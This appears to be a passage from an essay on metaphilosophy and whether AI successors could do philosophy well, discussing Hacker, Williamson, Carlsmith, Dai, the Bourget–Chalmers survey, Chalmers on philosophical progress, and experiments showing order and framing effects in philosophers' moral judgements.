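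W. V. Quine denied any sharp line between accepting a language and accepting a theory stated in it. Many philosophers think this refuted Carnap, though Graham Bird, in *Carnap's internal and external questions* (2003), argues that it leaves Carnap's central points untouched. If Quine is right, choosing a framework because it is simple and fruitful looks more like choosing a scientific theory for those reasons, and Carnap's position moves closer to the truth-tracking view. Carnap would have resisted this. Kienzler, in *Carnap's Conception of Philosophy*, quotes an interview in which Carnap denied that "scientific philosophy" shares the method or content of science.

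### Understanding without new facts

P. M. S. Hacker, an Oxford philosopher and a leading interpreter of Wittgenstein, sums up the view that philosophy aims at clarity by saying that it contributes to human understanding and not to human knowledge. In *Some Remarks on Philosophy and on Wittgenstein's Conception of Philosophy* (2015) he compares language to a net for catching facts. Competent speakers know how to use the net but find it hard to describe, and it gets tangled. The philosopher's job is to untangle it and show speakers that a knot in the net isn't a new kind of fact.

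Hacker argues, for example, that belief isn't a mental state, or a state of any kind, and so can't be identical with a state of the brain. Mental states such as anxiety or concentration can be interrupted and resumed, vary in intensity and stop when a person falls asleep. Beliefs do none of this. Nobody is interrupted while believing that the First World War ended in 1918, or stops believing it overnight. Hacker thinks that a reader who follows the argument learns something, but he calls it "realization" rather than discovery. The reader puts together rules they already followed and notices a consequence.

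Wittgenstein thought that philosophical confusion arises when language is idle, like an engine running without a load, but Hacker also finds it in working science. He thinks it is nonsense for neuroscientists to say that the brain decides before the person does, or for psychologists to say that autistic children have failed to develop a theory of mind. He points out that the second claim affects how people treat those children.

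Hacker also allows that ethics, politics and law involve more than clarification, and that philosophers may argue about how people should live and which laws suit a free society. This concession matters a great deal to anyone thinking about successors, because many of the questions people fear handing over are practical. Clarifying the word "same" might remove the mystery about Anna, but we would still have to decide whether to punish both women if Anna had committed a murder.

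The best-known objection is that the clarificatory view is itself a substantive and controversial philosophical thesis. Wittgenstein wrote that if anyone advanced theses in philosophy, everyone would agree to them, yet most philosophers disagree with much of what he wrote. Hacker replies that by "theses" Wittgenstein meant pronouncements about how reality must be, independently of language. On Hacker's reading, Wittgenstein's own remarks were reminders of how people use words, and "there are no theories in philosophy" only describes what philosophy now is. Anyone who rejects such a reminder has therefore misunderstood it rather than formed a different opinion. Rupert Read's *Wittgenstein as unreliable narrator* offers a different defence, reading the passage on stopping philosophy as a set of temptations for the reader to work through rather than a statement of Wittgenstein's position.

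Hacker's reply makes the view consistent but also hard to correct. He holds, for example, that understanding is akin to an ability. Diego Marconi, reviewing Hacker's book *Wittgenstein: Comparisons and Context* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, pointed out that "Did you understand what I said?" asks whether someone exercised an ability, not whether they have it. Hacker answered that understanding English and understanding a remark differ only in what the person understands. Both men know how to use the word, and each gave reasons for his account. This looks like an ordinary dispute in which either could be wrong. A self-correcting mind should be wary of any standard by which everyone who disagrees has failed to understand.

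The objection doesn't show that the view is false, though. The view could be a thesis and still be true, or it could be true of only some problems. Someone could give up the claim that all philosophy is clarification and still think the question about Anna rests on a confusion.

### Philosophy as one more science

Timothy Williamson, a former Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, is the most prominent current defender of the truth-tracking view. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* summarises his position that philosophy is a science but, like mathematics, not a natural one. He thinks it seeks knowledge, usually about things other than words or concepts. A philosopher of knowledge studies knowledge itself, just as an ornithologist studies birds and not the word "bird". In his view, philosophy has its own methods, but it differs from the other sciences no more than they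 differ from one another.

Philosophers can't usually run experiments to decide between theories. Williamson thinks they should compare theories much as scientists do, by fit, simplicity and strength. A theory fits well if it agrees with the evidence, including sound judgements about particular cases. It is simple if it needs few principles and exceptions, and strong if it is informative enough that it could turn out wrong in many ways. These qualities can conflict, since a theory with almost no content fits any evidence but is weak.

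The typical error on this account is overfitting. Suppose a scientist takes ten measurements that lie roughly along a straight line, each slightly off because the instrument is imperfect. A polynomial with ten adjustable coefficients can pass through all ten points. A straight line misses most of them, but it will usually predict the eleventh measurement far better, because the polynomial has also fitted the instrument's errors. In *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024), Williamson argues that philosophers overfit their theories to intuitions. Intuitions about strange cases often come from rules of thumb that work in everyday life but can fail elsewhere. A philosopher who adds a clause to a theory for every awkward intuition may therefore be fitting the theory to the errors these rules produce.

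The method might apply to Anna as follows. One theory holds that a later person is Anna if she has the right kind of memories of being Anna. It is simple and strong, but it implies that both copies are Anna, which is impossible. A common repair adds that there must be only one such person. This avoids the contradiction, but the added clause does little except deal with duplication, and it makes Anna's survival in Berlin depend on what happens in Lima. The repair looks like overfitting, as when a polynomial bends to reach a single point. A rival theory holds that Anna lasts as long as her body does, so she dies whenever the machine runs, whether it builds one copy or two. This theory is also simple and strong, but it conflicts with the common judgement that a single copy would be Anna.

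Someone who follows Williamson's method could reject that judgement if they could explain why people make it. Outside thought experiments, anyone who looks and talks like Anna and has her memories is Anna, so people have had no reason to learn a more careful rule. But the method wouldn't necessarily lead to the bodily theory. If surgeons moved Anna's brain into another body, most people would expect her to go with it, and the theory would need an exception of its own. The method aims at the true theory, and if it fails to reach it, millions of people could happily step into a machine that kills them.

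Williamson and Hacker disagree very deeply, as their treatment of vagueness shows. If the grains of a heap are taken away one at a time, at some point no heap is left, though no particular grain seems to make the difference. Williamson has long defended what he regards as the best theory of vagueness, that one grain does make the difference and people can't know which. This sounds absurd, but it preserves classical logic, which is simpler and stronger than the alternatives designed to avoid the conclusion. Hacker doesn't regard it as a theory at all, and lists the claim that all vagueness is a matter of ignorance among his examples of philosophers transgressing the bounds of sense.

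The main difficulty for the truth-tracking view is telling signal from error. A scientist can take more measurements, but a philosopher who suspects that an intuition is wrong can mostly only consult other intuitions, which may come from the same rule of thumb. Williamson's usual defence is to argue that each alleged difference between philosophy and the other sciences misdescribes philosophy, misdescribes the sciences or is minor. Here he can point out that mathematicians make progress without experiments, but they have proofs that other people can check line by line, and they agree much more than philosophers do about which premises they may start from.

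Colin McGinn, in *Philosophical Philosophy* (2021), combines elements of both views. He calls philosophy a science of its own kind, which aims at objective truth by making things intelligible. For example, it clarifies causation itself and not only the word. He regards thought experiments as real, though fallible, experiments, because nobody fixes the result in advance and others can repeat them. However, people who repeat a thought experiment and agree about the case may still be wrong, since a shared rule of thumb would also produce agreement. McGinn admits that the central problems of philosophy haven't been solved the way many scientific ones have, and suggests that they may lie at the limits of human intelligence.

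### Could the AIs that do science also do philosophy?

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* argues that, if Williamson is right, AIs able to automate the natural and formal sciences could automate philosophy too, since the fields' methods largely overlap. Williamson also thinks that philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers, some great and some mediocre. If so, philosophy should suit many AIs working in parallel on separate parts of a problem.

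Dai thinks philosophy and science use different methods. In a 2023 comment that the essay quotes, he wrote that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that the two seem to make progress in different ways, at least on the surface. He would find it suspicious if the same AI techniques worked equally well for both. In his reply to the essay, he asked why, if philosophy is just another science, it lags behind mathematics and natural science in formalisation, rate of progress, and how competent people have made AIs at it. The essay considers Dai more likely than Williamson to be correct, but not confidently.

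One possible explanation comes from a commenter who defined philosophy as the pursuit of truth where all known methods fail. By that definition, philosophy will always seem underdeveloped, because people stop calling a problem philosophical once they know how to solve it. McGinn disagrees, because he thinks scepticism and the mind-body problem will never become problems for another science. Even if the commenter is right, the definition doesn't help the optimist much, because AIs would still inherit the problems that nobody has a method for solving.

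Another commenter argued that scientists settle their basic terms and then move on, while philosophers have to study how people form concepts and must use concepts to do it. The essay's author replied that every science relies on words and concepts that could mislead scientists, so he thought the difference was at most one of degree. The case of Anna suggests that this difference can be large, because a biologist can define "organism" for a study and proceed, whereas choosing a definition is most of the problem in Anna's case.

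The inference also has a gap, because the sciences differ a great deal and AIs could master some of them long before others. Philosophy could be no more unusual than any other science and still come last. AIs' ability to do much of the work in chemistry is therefore weak evidence of when they will be able to do the same in philosophy. How easily errors show up matters more. A third participant in the discussion said that philosophers easily get stuck on wrong answers, because contradictions are harder to spot than in mathematics and wrong answers often don't conflict with anything observed. Copies with shared blind spots would make this worse, since each would find that the others' theories fitted its evidence.

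### Stretching a concept to a new case

Carlsmith describes a good deal of philosophy as working out how to apply familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. For instance, philosophers may propose that knowledge is justified true belief, and then consider someone who reads the right time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The belief is true and justified, but most people wouldn't call it knowledge. So philosophers adjust the definition, or sometimes the judgement, until the two fit, a process known as the search for reflective equilibrium. Carlsmith treats strange examples like the stopped clock as out-of-distribution cases.

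In his view, some new cases may have no objectively correct answer, such as whether people may use pigs in medical experiments. Different values lead to different verdicts, and different ways of refining the same values may too. People might still care a great deal that an AI refines values their way, because it is theirs, even though they couldn't describe it. This is why he speaks of "human-like" rather than correct philosophy. Teaching it to an AI might be more like bringing someone up in a culture than teaching mathematics. He allows that correct answers may exist, but doubts that the problem is limited to ethics. When science changes people's picture of the world, whether an old concept still applies may depend partly on whether they are inclined to keep using it.

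Personal identity could easily be like this. One society might get used to copying as a way to travel, and come to treat both women as Anna, with a shared past and separate futures. Another might hold a funeral for Anna and treat the women as her heirs. Each would keep part of our present concept, and there may be no fact that makes either mistaken. An AI advising either society would succeed if it extended the concept in a way that people there would endorse on reflection. It would go wrong if, for instance, it treated the Berlin copy as Anna because that kept its records simpler, and people there would disown that choice.

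Dai's reply to Carlsmith raises a problem for this approach. Philosophers disagree so much, even within a single tradition, that much of human philosophy must be wrong. Developers would apparently have to impose their own tradition on everyone else or build AIs that reproduce the whole range of views, and Dai finds neither acceptable. Carlsmith had anticipated part of this. He treats "whose philosophy?" as a version of the familiar question of whose values an AI should serve, and takes no strong position on either.

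The first half of Dai's objection assumes there are right answers. If a case has several acceptable extensions, two traditions can disagree about it without either being wrong. But the choice between traditions remains, and it may be harder on Carlsmith's view, because people who believe in a correct answer can at least hope that enough evidence will bring everyone to it.

### Finding one's way among the arguments

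Max Noichl, a philosopher at Utrecht University, suggests a more modest use of AI that doesn't depend on settling what philosophy is for. In *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, whose full title ends with Kant's phrase about orienting ourselves in thinking, he argues that AI can map what philosophers have already said. Philosophy is a huge network in which accepting one premise has consequences for many others, but philosophers add to it one essay at a time, and nobody maps the whole network.

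He tried this on 1,025 papers about the philosophy of AI. One language model picked out candidate positions from each paper. A larger one, GPT-4o, then defined the positions, found the passage where the author took a stance and scored it from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). This gave 6,059 distinct positions. An algorithm then placed papers on similar topics near each other and, within each topic, separated groups that took opposite sides. The resulting map looked sensible. For example, it separated papers that accepted John Searle's Chinese room argument, which says that running a program isn't enough for understanding, from papers that rejected it.

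A map like this could show someone drawn to the bodily theory which other commitments usually go with it and where philosophers have already attacked them, but it wouldn't settle whether Anna survives. To succeed, it must show readers which position they hold and what would follow from changing it. It must also represent the arguments correctly and not, for example, count a paper as support for a theory that the author describes only to reject. Noichl used English-language texts, mostly from one online archive and ten well-known journals, so his map can guide readers through only part of philosophy.

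Noichl doubted that the systems he tried in mid-2024 could produce interesting philosophy of their own. A model that reasoned better came out a few weeks after he wrote the piece, and much stronger ones have followed. These advances don't undermine his proposal, because he offered it as a lower bound on what AI could do. He added that if AIs became much better at reasoning, maps could help people follow what the AIs produced.

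### What a successor would need

If the truth-tracking view is correct, a successor mainly needs reliable methods, and people should want it to overrule them when its methods are better than theirs. If it concludes that copying kills, it ought to say so, even if every living philosopher disagrees. But McGinn suggests that philosophy lies at the edge of human ability, so people might be unable to follow the argument. They would then need some reason to trust the method other than liking its results. One such reason would be its record on questions whose answers people learned later, but few philosophical questions provide such a record.

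On the clarificatory view, a successor must be free of confusion. It should notice when a question has no factual answer, explain why, and leave the practical decision to people. Hacker holds that philosophers never lack information, only an overview of what they already know. If so, a language model that has read most of what people have written has enough material. But being able to use a word correctly doesn't provide that overview. Hacker points out that people use "almost" and "nearly" perfectly well without being able to say how they differ.

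Freedom from confusion is also hard to tell apart from indifference. If a developer trained an AI never to be puzzled, it would report that the question of whether digital minds suffer had disappeared. Wittgenstein wanted problems to disappear because someone had understood the confusion behind them. An observer who checks only whether the AI is still puzzled can't tell whether it has that understanding.

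If philosophy mostly extends concepts, a successor needs continuity with human practice, though not an exact match. Carlsmith thinks an AI with a slightly inhuman idea of honesty, refined in slightly inhuman ways, could still be honest in the cases that matter. The match would have to be closer in cases that are both subtle and very important. Copying is probably such a case. A successor that adopted the new practice too quickly might change what people meant by "survive" before they had decided whether they wanted to.

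A successor that couldn't tell which view was correct would still have to decide whether to let healthy people use Anna's machine for travel. Waiting would inconvenience them somewhat, but using the machine might kill them, so caution seems better. The same reasoning favours copying a patient who is about to die anyway, since the copy might be her and waiting won't save her.

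## How far philosophers have reached truth so far

In 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers about a simpler version of Anna's machine, a teletransporter that makes only one copy, out of new matter. Their paper *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023) reports that 35 percent said the traveller survives, 40 percent said she dies, and the rest gave some other answer.

If one of those two answers is true, at most four in ten respondents hold it. Disagreement limits philosophers' reliability in the same way on any question whose answers exclude each other, because the share who are right can't be larger than the share who hold the most popular answer. The share who are right could still be zero, since everybody could agree and be wrong.

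### What philosophers believe

Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 people to take their survey, and 1,785 (23 percent) completed it. Most of those invited were regular faculty in philosophy departments in six English-speaking countries, and the others worked elsewhere but published in English. Everyone got the same 40 main questions and at least ten from a further 60. They could accept an answer or lean toward it, choose several, or write their own. The figures below combine accepting and leaning, and leave out people who skipped a question or didn't know the issue well enough to answer.

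| Question | Answers, in percent |
|---|---|
| Is there an external world that people can know about? | Yes 80; no, reality is mental 7; no one can know 5 |
| Does God exist? | No 67; yes 19 |
| Are there moral facts? | Yes 62; no 26 |
| Do people have free will? | Yes, and determinism would not rule it out 59; yes, but determinism would rule it out 19; no 11 |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes 52; no 32 |
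| What is the basis of ethics? | Virtue 37; duties 32; consequences 31 |

Philosophers agree more about some practical questions. Eighty-two percent thought abortion in the first three months permissible, and 75 percent thought capital punishment impermissible. Eighty-two percent also thought the AI systems of 2020 were not conscious, but they split over future systems, with 39 percent accepting that some would be conscious and 27 percent rejecting it.

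Professional philosophers also disagree about what philosophy is for. When asked for philosophy's most important aim, 56 percent chose understanding, 42 percent truth or knowledge, and 31 percent wisdom. More than a quarter endorsed a combination, while 30 percent chose understanding alone and 18 percent chose truth or knowledge alone. Choosing understanding doesn't necessarily mean accepting the clarificatory view, because someone may think that understanding a thing requires true beliefs about it.

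Fifty-six percent of respondents said there is a lot of philosophical knowledge, and only 4 percent said there is none. They were more cautious about progress, with 42 percent seeing a lot and 47 percent a little. These answers are hard to reconcile with the table unless most of the knowledge concerns smaller questions, or many philosophers think they have knowledge that their colleagues lack.

The sample isn't perfectly representative. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were about one and a half times as common among respondents as in the target group, and specialists in other philosophical traditions were about half as common. Correcting for specialty and gender changed few results by more than three percentage points, but Bourget and Chalmers couldn't correct for differences they had no data on. They also drew their questions from English-language analytic philosophy, so we can't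 tell from the survey whether, say, Buddhist philosophers agree more.

A 2009 survey had asked 931 philosophers 30 of the same questions. Among people who answered both times, support for most positions shifted by less than two percentage points in eleven years. Bourget and Chalmers think this tends to confirm that philosophers seldom change their views. But these are net shifts, in which two people who swapped sides would cancel out, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

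### Why they don't agree more

Disagreement at one moment doesn't prove a lack of progress, since people count a question as big partly because they disagree about it. So Chalmers, in *Why Isn’t There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), looks at whether agreement has grown. His argument has two premises:

1. Philosophers as a group have not moved strongly toward agreement on the big questions.
2. If they have not moved strongly toward agreement, they have not moved strongly toward agreement on the truth.
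3. So they have not moved strongly toward agreement on the truth about the big questions.

The big questions are the ones that people in the field at the time would list as big. The movement counts as strong only if it matches what happened in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology over the same period.

The second premise can be denied because it compares philosophy with science, even though it looks like a truth of logic. Scientists might have converged strongly on falsehoods while philosophers moved slowly toward the truth. Chalmers finds this implausible, and the fact that aeroplanes fly presumably supports his view.

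The ideal historical evidence for the first premise would be surveys of philosophers, chemists and mathematicians from 1809 and 1909, but nobody carried them out. Chalmers instead compares the 23 problems that David Hilbert set for mathematicians in 1900 with those in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). By his count in 2014, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved seven. None of Russell's had led to universal agreement, and almost none had come close. The comparison is a little unfair to philosophy, because Hilbert was choosing targets for researchers and Russell was introducing beginners to old puzzles, but adjusting for this is unlikely to close such a wide gap.

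Chalmers accepts that philosophers have made progress. They understand the issues better, have better arguments, and agree on many smaller points, especially negative ones. The stock example, which he takes from Peter van Inwagen, is that knowledge isn't simply justified true belief. Cases like the stopped clock are supposed to show this. But in the 2020 survey, 24 percent of respondents still accepted or leaned toward that definition. Some of them may have had a looser version in mind, but one of the best candidates for a settled result is still less settled than people thought.

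He thinks convergence is slow because philosophical arguments nearly always have a premise that opponents can reject without giving up too much. Someone might argue that Anna can't survive as both copies, because one person can't be in Berlin and Lima at once. An opponent can answer that two people had shared her body all along. That is odd but not contradictory, and a philosopher can build a career on it. A physicist who rejects a well-replicated measurement has a much harder time. Philosophical arguments therefore tend to make each side more sophisticated and rarely eliminate one.

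Chalmers considers several reasons why the premises are so easy to reject: some questions have no objective answer, philosophers talk past each other, their theories are too remote from data, the profession rewards dissent, and human minds are badly suited to the work. He thinks each may be partly right, but that even together they don't explain what is special about these questions. It matters which reason explains most of the disagreement. If people disagree because there is no fact to find, or because they use words differently, their disagreement isn't a sign of bad reasoning. If human minds are unsuited to philosophy, a machine that learns from people may inherit the problem.

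Van Inwagen proposed that a successful argument must be able to convince an audience of ideal reasoners who start out neutral, even when an equally ideal opponent argues against it. He has suggested that no argument for a substantive philosophical thesis meets this standard. Chalmers replies that failing to persuade actual philosophers doesn't show that an argument would fail with ideal reasoners, because actual philosophers are far from ideal. He also considers a lower standard, that an argument must persuade every competent person who is still undecided. He suspects that few arguments for positive conclusions meet even that, because the best philosophers seem to disagree about as much as the rest.

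The first test has the advantage that popularity doesn't decide the result. Unfortunately, nobody can assemble the audience.

Van Inwagen also suspects that humans aren't clever enough for philosophy. He argues that philosophy must require some level of intelligence and that, given the record so far, people are either below that level or barely above it. He thinks it would be a coincidence if they were barely above it. Chalmers answers that people seem to be in that position with mathematics and science, which they can do, but only just. He leaves the matter open, but adds that if van Inwagen is right, enhanced humans or more intelligent artificial beings might still find the answers.

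### Whether anyone should believe a philosophical thesis

Some philosophers draw a harsher conclusion from this disagreement. Helen Beebee (2018), in *Philosophical Scepticism and the Aims of Philosophy*, argues that philosophers do not and cannot know many of the substantive claims they make. Suppose two equally able philosophers have read the same arguments but disagree about whether a teletransporter kills its user. Each must suppose that the other has made a mistake, but neither can point to one that the other would recognise, so it is hard to see what entitles either of them to be confident.

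Williamson defends judgements about imaginary cases as ordinary "what if" thinking, which people are generally good at. Beebee replies that this defence helps only with the judgements that philosophers already share. People often settle everyday "what if" disagreements by pointing to a fact. If I say that you would have missed the bus without your alarm clock, you can tell me that you were already awake, and I will change my mind. Beebee argues that philosophers who disagree about a thought experiment often have no such fact to offer each other.

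Comparing theories by their overall merits doesn't remove the difficulty. Beebee takes an example from a dialogue by David and Stephanie Lewis, in which Argle and Bargle argue about whether holes are material objects. By the end they agree that Argle's theory is clear and economical but conflicts somewhat with common sense. Argle thinks the advantages outweigh the conflict, and Bargle doesn't. If there is no agreed way to weigh simplicity against plausibility, two people can apply Williamson's criteria without error and end up with different theories.

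Beebee would have philosophers give up knowledge as their aim and look for positions that can withstand examination, of which there may be several.

Chalmers thinks this concedes too much. He says he would still know that he is conscious however many of his colleagues denied that consciousness exists. But he accepts that a community can't collectively know an answer its experts seriously dispute. Most philosophers also seem to think that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree; 70 percent of those who answered in 2020 said so. If so, both parties to a dispute can be rational, but one of them is still wrong. This also doesn't help an outsider, who may be quite sure that some philosopher knows whether digital minds suffer but have no idea which one.

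This kind of scepticism is also awkward to defend, because it is itself a philosophical thesis that many able philosophers reject, so by Beebee's own standards she probably doesn't know it. She could consistently put it forward as a position that withstands examination, and it does withstand a fair amount.

Aaron Segal (2024), in *Systematicity and Skepticism*, reaches an even stronger conclusion without relying on disagreement among philosophers. He starts from the claim that philosophical questions are thoroughly interconnected. Whether a person is a wholly material thing depends partly on when smaller things make up a larger one, which depends partly on vagueness, and so on through most of the subject. A view that looks plausible at first may turn out to imply something implausible three steps later, and a fourth step may make that implication look more plausible.

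Segal models an inquiry as a series of numbers between 0 and 1, each the confidence it would be rational to have in a claim at that stage. Suppose, for illustration, that confidence above 0.8 justifies belief and confidence below 0.2 justifies disbelief. An inquiry that runs 0.92, 0.95, 0.91 supports belief even if it keeps fluctuating within that range. If an inquiry runs 0.9, 0.4, 0.85, 0.1 and never settles, the verdict depends on when the inquirer happens to stop. Segal thinks philosophical inquiry is like the second case, and concludes that philosophers are never rationally permitted to believe a philosophical thesis. Mathematical questions are also connected to one another, but their plausible answers don't keep flipping as people look further.

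The weak point is the claim that the flipping would continue. Segal offers support for it but doesn't try to establish it definitively, and an inquiry with a history of reversals could still settle down later. He also notes that the instability comes from our limitations. Someone who saw every implication at the start would not be surprised by one later. A successor that could follow many more of the connections at once might therefore be entitled to beliefs that people are not, provided it didn't make mistakes about individual connections.

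### Problems that people did solve

Eric Dietrich, one of the most pessimistic philosophers on this question, argues in *There Is No Progress in Philosophy* (2011) that philosophers still work on exactly the same problems as the earliest Greeks. Daniel Stoljar, in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, thinks this confuses topics with questions. In his view, philosophers have studied the same topics for centuries, as historians have studied the fall of Rome, but have answered many of the questions their predecessors asked about them.

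His first example is Descartes's mind-body problem. Descartes identified matter with extension in space. Through geometry, he seemed to understand extension clearly enough to see that thought was something different, so he concluded that thought couldn't be material. After his death, philosophers and scientists came to believe that matter is whatever fills space, and nobody can learn what that is from geometry. The argument for dualism therefore fails, even if Descartes was right that thought isn't a kind of extension.

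Stoljar's other example is David Hume's problem of induction. Hume argued that it is never rational to infer that all emeralds are green from the fact that every observed emerald has been green. On Stoljar's reading, the problem consists of three claims that can't all be true:

- A reasonable belief about the world either comes from perception or follows logically from beliefs that do.
- Beliefs about the future do neither.
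- Some beliefs about the future are reasonable.

Nearly all philosophers now reject the first claim, because evidence can make a conclusion probable without guaranteeing it. Stoljar thinks many philosophical problems have this form, and that people often solve them by discovering that a supposed limit on what can be true or reasonable does not exist.

An obvious reply is that a new problem replaces each old one. Philosophers no longer ask whether thought is extension, but they now ask how a brain could produce experience. Stoljar says that this happens in every field. A historian who shows that the First World War led to the Second has made progress, even though people will then ask what caused the First. He answers the complaint that he has only found cases where philosophers rejected something by saying that when three claims conflict, the solution is to reject one of them.

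Peter Slezak's reply, also called *Is There Progress in Philosophy?* (2018), argues that some controversies about the mind are essentially the same as in the seventeenth century. His disagreement with Stoljar is partly about how to count questions. If a question includes the assumptions of the person who asked it, Stoljar has a strong case, and his examples are good evidence that people can find a hidden false assumption within a century or two. But someone who must decide whether a digital mind can suffer needs an answer to the question as it stands today. Learning why Descartes's argument fails helps them mainly by ruling out one bad reason for saying no.

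Philosophy's record also looks worse than it should because philosophers lose credit for their successes when these become separate fields. Physics was once called natural philosophy, and economics, psychology and much of logic separated later, as people found more decisive methods for them. When a commenter on *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* asked how many fields had split off in the past 150 years, others suggested psychology, mathematical logic (which they thought had separated by about 1930), and the logics of necessity and knowledge that computer scientists now use.

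Chalmers accepts that this explains part of the pattern. However, the new sciences often didn't answer the original question. Psychologists have learned a great deal about minds without settling how the mind relates to the body. And if the easier questions move into the sciences, something must make the remaining ones harder, and the move doesn't explain what that is.

Dai's favourite example of progress is the development of probability and decision theory, which started this debate. He thinks people who noticed flaws in the universal prior found an objective truth that doesn't depend on any peculiarity of human minds. If a Bayesian machine can't see the flaws, that seems to show only that the machine is defective. He contrasts this with ethics, where objective answers either don't exist or are much harder to find. But he wasn't sure how to check the intuition, and a machine built differently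 might call humans defective.

Even this field has stubborn disputes. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box that visibly contains a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would take both. In the 2020 survey, 39 percent of respondents would take both boxes, 31 percent would take one, and 30 percent gave another answer. People have built a powerful and widely used theory of rational choice, but they still disagree about what it recommends in a case that takes only a few sentences to describe.

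Philosophers have still made more progress than evolution would lead us to expect. Dai compares this puzzle to the older one of why mathematics works so well in physics, and hopes that thinking about it will be as fruitful. McGinn also assumes that nothing in our ancestors' lives selected for philosophical ability, but uses this to explain why philosophers have achieved so little. Chalmers points out that nothing obviously selected for abstract mathematics either, yet people are good at it. So evolution can't fully explain either the successes or the failures.

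### How well experts judge a case

Philosophers rely heavily on judgements about particular cases, and psychologists have found that ordinary people's judgements shift with things that shouldn't matter. The usual defence is that philosophers are experts. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that this defence works only if philosophers' intuitions are both different from and better than other people's. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, notes that this is relatively easy to test, since researchers can give experts the same cases.

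In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman presented moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. The order affected all three groups' answers to a similar degree. It also affected which principles the philosophers later endorsed. One was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means to saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect. Sixty-two percent of the philosophers endorsed it after one order of cases and 46 percent after the other.

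*Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015) describes a larger experiment designed to eliminate the effect. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone considered two cases in which a runaway boxcar would kill five people. In one (Switch), someone flips a switch to divert it onto a track where it kills one person. In the other, someone stops it by pushing a person into its path (Push) or dropping them through a trapdoor (Drop). Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

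People who saw Switch first rated it 3.2 on average, or slightly good, while those who saw it second rated it 4.2, or slightly bad. The difference is 0.62 standard deviations, conventionally a medium-sized effect. People were also more likely to give Push and Switch the same rating when Push came first (45 percent) than when Switch did (24 percent). Philosophers were not detectably more resistant to these order effects than the others. Among the 99 professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated their two cases the same rose from 26 to 56 percent, which if anything is a larger shift, although the sample was small.

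Wording affected answers even more. Participants read about a disease that would kill 800 people, or a similar nuclear accident, and chose between two programmes. One would certainly save 200 of the 800, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save no one. Among philosophers, 79 percent chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would die, but 32 percent did when the same options were described by how many would be saved. The corresponding figures for other academics were 83 and 43 percent.

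Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering, and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took roughly twice as long to answer, but neither effect was detectably smaller. Participants who already knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise, or reported having had a stable opinion beforehand did no better.

The wording effect might be rational if readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200 and "600 people will die" to mean at least 600, because the first version would then describe a better safe option. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation, because experts should have known that the numbers were meant to be exact, and because answers to the second scenario moved toward those for the opposite wording. They allow that some other rational explanation might work.

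The experiment is much less informative about the principles philosophers defend. This time, the order of cases had no detectable effect on whether they endorsed double effect, and too few participants matched the original conditions for a proper comparison with 2012. But the cases did affect answers about another principle. Of the philosophers who had seen Drop, 32 percent said that harming someone face to face is morally better than doing it impersonally, compared with 22 percent of those who had seen Push.

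Unlike someone answering a questionnaire in a minute or two, a philosopher writing a paper can put both wordings side by side, spend months on the argument, and hear from people who dislike her conclusion. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite earlier studies in which philosophers did unusually well on maths problems with tempting wrong answers, and philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments better than comparison groups did. These skills might help philosophers catch a bad intuition later. The questionnaire experiments covered only moral cases, so their results may not carry over to logic or the philosophy of mind.

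Still, a careful argument can start from an unreliable judgement, and the people who said they had already made up their minds were no steadier than the rest. Some of these errors should cancel out across a profession if its members meet the cases in different orders, but not if everyone learns from textbooks that put Switch first. Going by the 2015 figures, about 76 percent of readers would think that pushing is worse than switching if they saw Switch first, and about 55 percent if they saw it second. Most readers would hold that view in either order, but if a philosopher cited how widely people share it, that level of agreement would partly reflect the order of the cases in the textbook.

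## Computational descriptions of philosophical reasoning

Philosophers' judgements shift with the order and wording of cases, yet philosophers have produced decision theory and several sciences. A few people interested in AI have tried to describe a process that could produce both results, using ideas from computer science about how hard a problem is, how an answer can be checked, and whether a procedure ever finishes. If the description were exact enough, people taking the white-box approach could program it.

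### Questions without a method

Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* starts from the idea that philosophy is what people do with confusing questions, or with questions for which they have no established method. People can check whether 8,051 is prime by dividing it by smaller numbers, but to decide whether insects matter morally, they have to work out along the way what would count as an answer.

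Dai then suggested that when people lack methods for a question, it is often because the question is out of distribution, meaning far from the situations in which they learned their concepts. Besides insects, he mentioned the moral status of simple programs that learn from rewards, and whether torturing one person is worse than giving an enormous number of people a speck of dust in the eye. He thought that machine learning systems extrapolate to such cases more or less at random, while humans can potentially extend their concepts correctly by doing philosophy. This describes what philosophy achieves when it goes well, but not which steps lead there, or what makes one way of extending "matters morally" to insects correct and another wrong.

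If philosophy can handle the problems other methods can't, it may be a fully general way of solving problems. Dai thought it might be, and saw no particular reason to think it isn't. But philosophy is very slow, and a person can spend a lifetime on a philosophical problem without being justified in feeling confident about it. So it makes sense to use philosophy mainly to find faster methods for whole classes of problems, as Dai thinks people did when they worked out scientific method, logic and decision theory. Metaphilosophy would use philosophy to find faster methods for doing philosophy itself.

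Some commenters doubted that this would make the problem easier. One said that nobody would expect much from a person who couldn't understand mathematics and decided to work on metamathematics instead. Another pointed out that automating a skill is usually harder than having it. For example, people could walk long before they could program a robot to walk. This commenter expected metaphilosophy to come late. Philosophers would first have to solve many problems, then notice that a few "generators", such as translating a problem into one of several standard forms, had produced most of the solutions. They would then have to find reasons to trust those generators with new problems.

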